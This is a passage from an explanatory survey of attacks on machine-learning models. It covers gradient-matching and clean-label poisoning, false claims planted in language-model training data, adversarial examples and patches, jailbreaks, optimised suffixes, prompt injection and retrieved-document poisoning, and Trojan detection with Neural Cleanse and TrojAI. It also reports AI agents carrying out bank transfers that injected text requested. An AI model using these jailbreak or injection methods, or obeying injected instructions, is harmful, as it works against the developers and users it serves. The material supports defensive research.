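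Even this experiment started from a network that had already been trained. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first clean-label attack on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch, using an approximate solution to the bilevel problem. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduces gradient matching, which needs less computation. Training on the fish with the label "dog" would push the weights towards the wrong answer. Gradient matching alters correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from the mislabelled fish, and training on them moves the victim's weights as if that fish were in the training set.

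With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials on a network trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for the full MetaPoison method and 1.25% for the feature-collision objective. Geiping and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in under four hours on one graphics processor, and estimate that MetaPoison would have taken over 500 days. The attack depends on knowing something about the victim network. On a stricter benchmark, poison made with one network design succeeded 45% of the time against the same design but 8% of the time against a quite different one, unless the attacker prepared it with several designs at once.

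### False claims in language models

An attacker can poison a language model without a trigger by putting a false statement in its training data, hoping the model will repeat it to anyone who asks about the subject.

Alber, Yang and others tested this in a paper in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, and a small amount was enough to produce harmful models. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) puts the amount at 0.001% of the training tokens and calls the rise in harmful outputs significant. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a Trojan.

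The proposed defence checks the model's medical answers against a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 85.7%. If the 91.9% is the share of harmful answers it flagged, the F1 score implies that about one in five flagged answers was harmless. The defence checks only the model's output, so it doesn't depend on whether the attack used a trigger.

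Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, consider how an outsider could get such text into a training set by posting automated comments on public web pages. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived developers' filters for poor-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a comment aimed at a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Getting 250 poisoned pages through would then take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for a program that posts automatically.

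Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or other unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims kept their meaning. A claim in ordinary prose may therefore be harder to remove than some of the triggers and payloads researchers use to plant Trojans.

Graf and her co-authors wrote short passages that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They mixed these into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at rates from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens. The models came to favour the attacker's company in sentences they had not seen before. Later training on clean examples of helpful and safe answers weakened this preference, more so in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.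 This is encouraging for developers of large models, although Graf and her co-authors tested none near the size of current commercial ones.

A model that repeats a false claim may not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued the training of eight language models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. In direct comparisons, the models rated the false capital as more likely than the true one at least 95.8% of the time. The models were then tested in a guessing game, in which a program asked seven yes-or-no questions about which four of eight city cards included the capital, then picked the card that best fitted the answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on the true statements.

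The poisoning also caused errors other than the planted answer. One model's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Some of its answers apparently fitted the true capital and others the false one, and a mixture of the two can match a third city.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds, and had charged 24 with starting fires deliberately. After training on these posts, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. The numbers are small, and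 the count for the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs. These posts also made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than in the medical experiment.

### Does poisoning aim to lower accuracy on everything?

Liu and colleagues (2017) say that Trojans and poisoning both involve manipulated training data but have different objectives. In their account, poisoning aims to reduce accuracy on all legitimate inputs, whereas a Trojan leaves normal performance almost unaffected.

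This fairly describes availability poisoning, the kind that Liu and his co-authors cite. Their leading example is the attack on SVMs, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes that attack's goal as misclassifying as many samples as possible. Even for availability poisoning, "all" is too strong. In one experiment, Fowl and his co-authors altered only the photographs of people who wanted protection from face recognition. Accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, and the attack could succeed without affecting anyone else.

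The claim fails for targeted poisoning. The attack on the dog-and-fish classifier lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average, the same as the gap between Liu and colleagues' own Trojaned networks and their clean one. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) notes that this kind of attack can't be detected from overall performance. False facts in language models can be equally hard to detect with a general test. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, one of Tian and Rizoiu's models scored 4.39 points lower after training on false capitals, but a model given the same training with true capitals lost almost as much. The 0.31-point difference between them was small enough to be chance.

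The claim was already incomplete in 2017, since Geiping and his co-authors trace the division between poisoning that attacks integrity and poisoning that attacks availability to a 2010 paper by Barreno and others. A version of the contrast still appears in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which describes data poisoning as ranging from label flipping, which degrades overall performance, to backdoors, which preserve clean accuracy. This improves on the 2017 version by counting Trojans planted through data as poisoning, but it could leave a reader thinking that any poison that preserves clean accuracy must have a trigger.

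### Is the target a trigger?

If a poisoned model works normally except on one picture of a fish, that picture could be called the trigger. Some of the researchers who developed targeted poisoning describe it this way. Shafahi and colleagues say that the target gains a "backdoor" into the base class, and Geiping and colleagues call their attack "a backdoor that is only triggered for a specific image".

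The formal definition of a Trojan supports them. Its second part is an average over triggered inputs, and nothing in it requires more than one. With a single target t and a chosen label c, the attacker's objective becomes

E[L(f(x), y)] + λ L(f(t), c)

which a successful targeted attack makes small. Nor does a trigger have to be something added to an input, as the examples of Judi Dench's voice and the spy's face show. One version of the *PoTrojan* attack responds to a single exact photograph, and its authors call it a Trojan.

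By contrast, an attacker can normally reuse a trigger. Anyone with a yellow sticker can put it on a stop sign that did not exist when the model was trained, but someone who has poisoned a model to misclassify one particular fish can't use that attack on another fish. Shafahi's and Geiping's groups both draw this distinction, even though they use the word "backdoor". An attack with a trigger works on inputs the attacker didn't know about in advance, but it requires control of the input at the time of use. Targeted poisoning requires no such control, but the attacker must choose the target before training.

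Counting single inputs as triggers would also make the word nearly meaningless. Every imperfect classifier gets some pictures wrong, and each of those pictures would count as a trigger. Only the attacker's intention would separate a Trojan from an ordinary error. The word fits false facts even less well, because a question about the capital of France is neither rare nor secret, and everyone who asks it may get the false answer.

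There is no sharp line between the two cases. If poison aimed at one photograph of a man also changed the model's answer for new photographs of him, his face would work much as Dench's voice did. A useful test is therefore whether some feature also causes the wrong answer on inputs the attacker never saw. By that test, the attacks on a single fish or bird are targeted poisoning without a trigger, and the one-photograph version of *PoTrojan* would not count as a Trojan. A defender who searches a model for a pattern that changes its answer on many inputs may find a yellow square, but a model poisoned against one fish contains no such pattern.

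## Evasion: changing the input to an unaltered model

An evasion attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the model. Even if nobody tampered with the training, the attacker looks for inputs that the model still gets wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had fooled simple spam filters this way by 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks.

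### The smallest change that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial example" and a definition. For an image x that the network classifies correctly, and a wrong class c that the attacker wants instead, they look for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r; θ) = c, with every pixel of x + r in the valid range

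Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. The parameters θ stay fixed, whereas a Trojan attacker tries to change them. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label c. They adjusted the weight to find a small change that made the model predict c.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports finding an adversarial example very close to every image tested, on every network studied. With MNIST pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% right.

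### The gradient sign step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper method. They set a limit ε on how much any pixel may change, then look for the change η that raises the loss most:

maximise L(f(x + η; θ), y) subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

For small changes, the loss is roughly linear in η:

L(f(x + η; θ), y) ≈ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ gᵢηᵢ

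where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i. Each pixel adds its own term gᵢηᵢ to the sum, so the attacker can choose each ηᵢ separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

η = ε sign(∇ₓL)

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x to move x in the direction that raises the loss, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters θ to lower it.

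Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If the score was 2, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.88 to 0.13. If the attacker instead picked each pixel's direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only 0.14.

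Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a simple linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. With the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. Much smaller changes can be enough for a photograph; in their best-known example, a change about the size of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file made a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

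*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that networks are vulnerable to evasion because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found evidence against it. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the original image and its altered version lay on different pieces. The network was also less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The attack can still work without such linearity, as long as the gradient points in a useful direction.

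When the loss is far from linear, one large step can miss a better adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a stronger version that takes several smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ; θ), y)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. After each step, Π returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit. For example, if ε is 8 brightness levels and α is 2, the attacker recomputes the gradient every 2 levels. This method is called projected gradient descent. To get a particular wrong answer c, the attacker uses c as the label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

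### Attacking a model through queries or a substitute

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute these gradients directly. Someone who can only send queries can estimate the gradients if the model returns probabilities. The attacker submits the image with one pixel slightly brighter, then with that pixel slightly darker, and compares the two outputs. Doing this for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries for a single gradient, and large photographs take far more. Vassilev and colleagues report that better methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for a whole attack.

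Some services return only the predicted class. An attacker can then start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original image in small random steps, undoing any step that makes the model's answer correct. The result looks increasingly like the original, but the model still misclassifies it.

An attacker can also find inputs that fool a substitute model and try them on the real one. Papernot and others trained a substitute on synthetic inputs labelled by the target model. According to Liu and colleagues, this worked against networks hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

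Adversarial examples vary widely in how well they transfer to other models. Szegedy and his co-authors tested two small networks that made no mistakes on the original training images. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the adversarial examples made for the smaller one, and the smaller network misclassified 20.3% of those made for the larger. The researchers tried to change each image as little as possible, which may explain the low rates.

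Real attackers may use simpler methods than these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Universal perturbations

The attacks above compute a new change for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes a network's answer on most images:

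‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of the pattern v, and the second requires it to change the model's answer on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. The algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current v does not change the answer for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit if necessary.

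"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed a pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 sample images, changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. It tested each pattern on 50,000 new photographs, and also tried it on the other five networks.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Answers changed on that network | Answers changed on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
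| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

These figures are not directly comparable with a Trojan's attack success rate, because they count any change of answer, including a change from one wrong label to another, and the attacker did not choose the new label. However, most of the altered images were assigned to a few dominant classes.

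The pattern works like a trigger, although nobody planted it. A Trojan attacker can choose any trigger T and then change θ to make the second part of the Trojan objective, E[L(f(T(x)), τ(y))], small. An attacker using a targeted universal perturbation leaves θ unchanged and searches for a T that already makes this term small. Liu, Ma and colleagues did both in their attack on face recognition, first fitting a trigger to the network and then retraining the network to respond to it.

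*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that a universal perturbation differs technically from an ordinary adversarial perturbation only in that the same pattern must be used for all inputs. There is no natural cutoff for how many inputs the pattern must fool to count as universal.

### Adversarial patches

A universal perturbation changes the whole image, which is difficult to do to a physical scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printable sticker instead. They look for the patch p that maximises

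E[log P(c | A(p, x, l, t))]

where c is the attacker's chosen class and A places the patch on image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. Averaging over images, locations and transformations favours a patch that works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network classified a banana on a table correctly with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker beside the banana, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. They suggest that the sticker works because a classifier has to give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick the most prominent one. The sticker was more prominent to the network than a real toaster, and a picture of a toaster pasted into the scene worked much less well.

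Earlier researchers had fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel in each, but they chose the pixel separately for each image and accepted any wrong answer. A patch that forces one chosen answer in any scene has to be much larger. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a phone app whose model they had not used to design it, the patch worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, adds that changes of viewpoint and other natural variations stop patches from fooling classifiers consistently in the physical world.

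The survey also describes black and white stickers that make standard classifiers misread road signs by exploiting weaknesses the classifiers already had. The stickers resemble the yellow square in the BadNets experiment, but that square had a modest effect on an unattacked network and became a reliable attack only after someone had poisoned the training data.

### Suffixes, jailbreaks and prompt injection

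Attackers of language models search for whole tokens to add or replace, because they can't change a word by a small amount ε. In one common method, the attacker appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts them to raise the probability that the answer begins with a word such as "Sure". A model that begins this way is more likely to comply. The attacker can use gradients to pick promising replacements, or try random ones and keep those that help.

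Some of these suffixes work on many requests, like a universal perturbation. Vassilev and colleagues note that they can also transfer between models, so an attacker can compute a suffix on a model with public weights and then use it against a model available only as a service.

A *jailbreak* is any prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output, and many need no optimisation. Some exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who never refuses. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language or an encoded string. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, using one model to write them and another to judge whether they worked.

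In *prompt injection*, the attacker's text overrides the application developer's instructions to the model. The injection is *direct* if the attacker is the user. It is *indirect* if the attacker puts the text in something the model will read while handling another user's request, such as an email or a web page. That user is often the victim.

All of these can fit a broad definition of evasion, since the attacker controls the input and leaves the model unchanged. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has a narrower definition, which lists evasion only among attacks on predictive systems. It puts direct prompting and indirect prompt injection in separate categories, under attacks on generative systems. An optimised suffix that makes a chatbot comply is therefore a direct prompting attack. If someone rewords an abusive comment so that a language model used as a filter labels it harmless, that is closer to evasion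 in NIST's sense, because the model is doing a predictive task.

Separating jailbreaks from evasion makes sense because the goals differ. An adversarial example makes a classifier give a wrong label, whereas a jailbroken model may give an accurate answer that its owner wanted it to withhold. But Vassilev and colleagues do not separate them entirely. Their section on evasion includes a jailbreak in which the attacker draws a forbidden word in text characters, and they compare optimised suffixes with evasion attacks on classifiers.

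Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing changes its parameters, so it isn't evasion under either definition, even if it produces the same harmful answers as an evasion attack.

### Poisoned documents at the time of use

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can add a document to the collection may be able to control the answers to particular questions. Researchers often call this "knowledge base poisoning", and PoisonedRAG is one such attack.

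Despite its name, the attack does not poison the training data. The document becomes part of x when the model answers a question, without changing θ. NIST classes the attack as indirect prompt injection, which requires resource control, not training data control. Deleting the document from the collection stops the model from retrieving it again, but deleting a poisoned training document does not repair a model that has already learned from it.

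A false claim on a web page works as an input attack if a chatbot reads the page while answering a question. If a developer later trains a new model on the page, the same claim becomes training-data poisoning, and the new model may repeat it without reading the page again.

### How robust current models are

Defences against evasion have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe work that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and later work that defeated 13 proposed defences with attacks tailored to each one. They consider adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), smoothing with random noise, and formal verification more resilient. Formal verification tries to prove that no small change to the input can alter the answer, but it is too slow for large networks. The other two usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

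In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when the retrained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Vassilev and colleagues concluded in a March 2025 NIST report that the current generation of language models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. Developers can add a second model to screen inputs and outputs, but attackers can fool that model too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the first. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people have access to it. For example, developers might prevent a model that reads untrusted email from sending money.

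Krčo and colleagues found something similar in their 2026 voice-Trojan experiment, where AI agents often made the bank transfer that the altered transcript requested. However, the request appeared to come from the user, so obeying it was a more understandable mistake than following instructions on a strange web page. Neither source establishes how well the strongest models of late 2026 resist these attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation can go out of date when someone finds a new attack or a model gains new capabilities.

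### Do triggers come from a different distribution?

Liu and colleagues (2017) propose distinguishing Trojans from evasion by their inputs. They call the range of inputs that the buyer expects the "legitimate distribution". In their account, triggers come from a different distribution, while adversarial examples lie within the legitimate one.

The second half of this claim is wrong because an input can be close to ordinary data without being ordinary itself. A handwritten 7 altered by the gradient sign method differs only slightly from the original at each pixel, but a pen and scanner would almost never produce that pattern of changes. Szegedy and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling near an image rarely finds, and Goodfellow and colleagues had called them unlikely to occur naturally. The toaster patch is an even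 clearer counterexample, since it doesn't resemble anything in an ordinary photograph.

The first half fails too, because a trigger can be an ordinary input, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024 or a recording of Judi Dench. Even the spy's face in Liu and colleagues' example is a doubtful case. They define the legitimate distribution as the faces of people with access to the building, but an access-control system also has to turn strangers away. A sensible buyer would therefore test it on the faces of strangers, a group that includes the spy.

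Both kinds of attack can therefore use both kinds of input:

| | Could plausibly occur in ordinary use | Would almost never occur by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger | The year 2024 in a prompt | A particular pattern of random noise blended into a face |
| Evasion | A cropped or blurred phishing page | A gradient sign pattern or a toaster patch |

### Does only a Trojan need earlier interference?

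Liu and colleagues also distinguish the attacks by timing, saying that attackers inject Trojans during training but carry out evasion after deployment. This is closer to the truth, but Rowhammer attacks plant Trojans in models that are already running. A better distinction is that a Trojan's trigger works only after someone has altered the model, whereas evasion requires no change to it.

Whether the attacker alters the victim's model determines how to classify the difficult cases. A universal perturbation acts like a trigger, but it exploits unaltered parameters, so it is evasion. An attacker who trains a substitute model does a lot of preparation, but changes only their own copy, so this is also evasion. Although OneFlip also optimises a trigger, it is a Trojan attack because it changes a single bit of the victim's model in memory.

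Vassilev and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. This requirement holds for BadNets, but not for every Trojan. A Rowhammer attacker doesn't need the training data, and the voice Trojan can work when the victim speaks. NIST's own taxonomy also allows for backdoors planted through the training code.

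Earlier interference with the model separates Trojans only from evasion, since poisoning a model to misclassify one fish also requires it. A buyer may also be unable to check whether such interference happened. If the buyer finds a small pattern that changes the model's answer on most images, they may not be able to tell from the pattern alone whether somebody planted it.

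## Telling a planted Trojan from a natural weakness

A buyer who has a model's weights but no triggered inputs can search the model for a pattern that behaves like a trigger. Researchers call this trigger inversion. It often finds planted Trojans, but it also finds patterns nobody planted, so the buyer then has to work out whether a given pattern was planted.

### How trigger inversion works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential early method that relies on two properties of a typical Trojan. The trigger sends almost any image to the attacker's target class, and the attacker keeps the trigger small so that people overlook it. The smallest patch that sends every image to the target class should therefore be much smaller than the equivalent patch for any other class.

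A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ, which is a set of pixel colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The defender applies it to an image x like this:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each class c, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ L(f(A(x, m, Δ); θ), c) + λ|m|

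The sum runs over a set of clean images and is small when the model assigns the altered images to c. The term |m| adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the pixels replaced. Because the mask can take fractional values, gradient descent can adjust it gradually. Wang and colleagues change λ during the search so that more than 99% of the altered images end up in class c.

This gives one mask size per class, and the defender looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose ten classes need masks of 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives about 18.5, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The 12-pixel mask is 85.5 pixels below the median, so its class has a score of 85.5/18.5, or about 4.6. No other class scores above 1.3. Wang and colleagues treat a class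 as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

Wang and colleagues tested six Trojaned models and a clean version of each. Four had Trojans planted by the BadNets method, and the other two were face-recognition models that Liu, Ma and colleagues had altered by retraining. The most suspicious class scored above 3 in every Trojaned model and below 2 in every clean one. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, however, the test flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the infected one. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem in practice, because those classes are easier to attack than the others and the owner may want to know.

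The recovered triggers were not exact copies of the planted ones:

| Model | Planted trigger (pixels) | Recovered trigger (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Retrained face model, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Retrained face model, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

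In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the two retrained models, it appeared elsewhere and looked different. The recovered square was at least ten times smaller than the original and the recovered watermark about six times smaller, although Wang and colleagues describe both as at least ten times smaller. All the recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images.

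Wang and colleagues found that planting one trigger in the retrained face models also made the models respond to patterns that the attacker had never used. This doesn't fit the "only if" in their definition of a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears "if and only if" a specific trigger is present.

### The same search finds patterns nobody planted

Neural Cleanse keeps the parameters θ fixed and searches for a trigger, as an evasion attacker does when computing a targeted universal perturbation or an adversarial patch. The evasion attacker usually sets a maximum size and looks for the pattern that succeeds most often, while Neural Cleanse sets a success rate and looks for the smallest pattern. Neither calculation depends on how θ got its values.

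The search will therefore return a pattern for every class of a clean model too. If nothing smaller works, the mask can cover the whole image and replace it with a picture of the class. A pattern suggests a Trojan only if it is unusually small compared with those for other classes, and a class can have such a pattern even if no one planted a Trojan.

In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. For a CIFAR-10 model, the recovered trigger for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so the model's response to it was arguably correct.

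Neural Cleanse can also miss real Trojans. According to *Pick your Poison*, the search sometimes gets stuck at a poor solution and fails to find the simple patches it was designed for. The outlier test assumes that most classes are uninfected, and the size comparison assumes a small trigger. An attacker can break the second assumption with a faint pattern that covers the whole image, as Chen and colleagues did with blended noise.

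Some theoretical work supports expecting planted triggers to be smaller. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, for an input with d numbers, a natural adversarial example needs a change of size about √d, while activating their undetectable backdoor takes a change of about d^ε for some small ε. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, those sizes are 100 and about 2.5. But a small trigger helps a defender only if the search can find it, and a cryptographic backdoor can hide its trigger from any efficient search.

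### Why a dataset cannot show who planted a pattern

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples, usually by treating them as outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that this cannot work in general, because without some knowledge of how the clean data is distributed, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

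Suppose 1% of the photographs in a road-sign dataset show a yellow square and carry the label "speed limit". An attacker may have added them, or they may come from a town that really puts yellow squares on its speed-limit signs. Both histories can produce the same dataset, so a program given only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases. If it removes the photographs, it deletes good data when the signs are real, and if it keeps them, it misses the attack when there was one.

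A person can spot mislabelled poisoned examples only by using knowledge that isn't in the dataset, such as what a stop sign looks like. That knowledge doesn't help against a clean-label attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every working defence must make assumptions about the attack or the data, often without stating them. They propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Under this assumption, they derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees and report that it works well in practice.

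The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data is plausible for a BadNets attack, where a few examples with a bright patch are enough to override everything else in the picture. It is less plausible when the attacker deliberately weakens the trigger, as Turner and colleagues did by using a faint pattern in training and a stronger one when attacking the trained model. Clean data can also contain a strong feature, such as a photographer's watermark that appears on most pictures of one class. An algorithm that looks for the strongest feature could remove the watermarked pictures and leave the poisoned ones. Its guarantee holds only if the assumption does, and the defender cannot check the assumption from the data alone.

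The result concerns datasets, but a buyer who has only the finished model is no better off, because two histories that produce the same dataset will also produce the same model if the training run is the same. Extra information can help, such as a trusted copy of the original model or a collection of similar models known to be clean.

### TrojAI's large-scale test

The US programme TrojAI tested how much such extra information helps. Its teams studied trigger inversion and a less computationally demanding method, weight analysis, in which a program checks the weights for statistical signs of tampering without running the model. Reese and colleagues published the results in January 2026.

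In each round, the test teams released some models labelled clean or Trojaned, and competing teams used them to develop detectors. The detectors then ran without human help on models that the test teams had kept secret. Competitors could submit about twice a day, so they could tune a detector to the secret test set by trial and error. The test teams kept a third set of models to check for this.

The Trojans became more varied as the programme went on. Some image triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. The test teams also added triggers to training examples where they were meant to have no effect and kept the correct labels, so that a model learned the trigger's conditions as well as its pattern. A search for one small patch that works on every image is badly suited to finding many of these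 Trojans. In object-detection models, a trigger could make the model miss an object, detect one that wasn't there or put one in the wrong place.

The main metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. One form of weight analysis trained a classifier on statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the largest weight. Another fed selected weights directly into a linear classifier, in most versions after subtracting the weights of a reference model.

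| Task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier, best of seven versions | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | n/a | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | n/a | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

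Weight statistics also scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three rounds on models that detect malware.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. One experiment supports the claim about weight analysis: when the dataset and type of trigger were held constant, weight statistics became less reliable as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this result too, because a larger model also gives the detector more features to learn from, and so requires more training examples.

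Across rounds, model size is a poor predictor of how well weight statistics detect Trojans. They did much better on the question-answering models, which averaged about 0.57 gigabytes, than on the February 2023 object-detection models, which averaged about 0.30. The object-detection round had an unusually diverse set of triggers, which may have mattered more than size.

The evidence on trigger inversion is also mixed. One team compared statistics of the raw weights with statistics of the model's gradients on inputs carrying candidate triggers. The candidate triggers raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 on the September 2022 image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on one set of malware detectors. But the linear classifier scored 0.99 on the same image classifiers without triggers. On the February 2023 object-detection models, the gradient method scored 0.51, barely better than guessing.

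The comparison also depends on how the test teams made the models. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis suited models fine-tuned from a common original, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. A buyer's choice of method should therefore depend partly on whether the original model is available.

The high scores also depend on having many labelled models to learn from. Competitors in the rounds listed above had between 120 and 288, but someone who buys or downloads a single model usually has no collection of Trojaned versions of it. TrojAI's later rounds were more realistic in this respect, and some provided only one clean model and one Trojaned one.

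About half of TrojAI's models had Trojans, presumably a far higher share than on public websites. Suppose a detector catches 95% of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models in a collection have Trojans, 95% of the flagged models will have them. If only one model in 1,000 has a Trojan, fewer than 2% of the flagged models will.

### Natural Trojans

A model wrongly flagged as Trojaned may still have a real weakness. Reese and colleagues use "natural Trojan" for a vulnerability that a model picks up from ordinary data by learning a misleading shortcut. Their example is a classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass and so associates grass with cows. An attacker could exploit this by putting a grassy background behind another animal. TrojAI's test teams looked for such weaknesses in large language models and image classifiers, partly by attacking the classifiers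 with patches.

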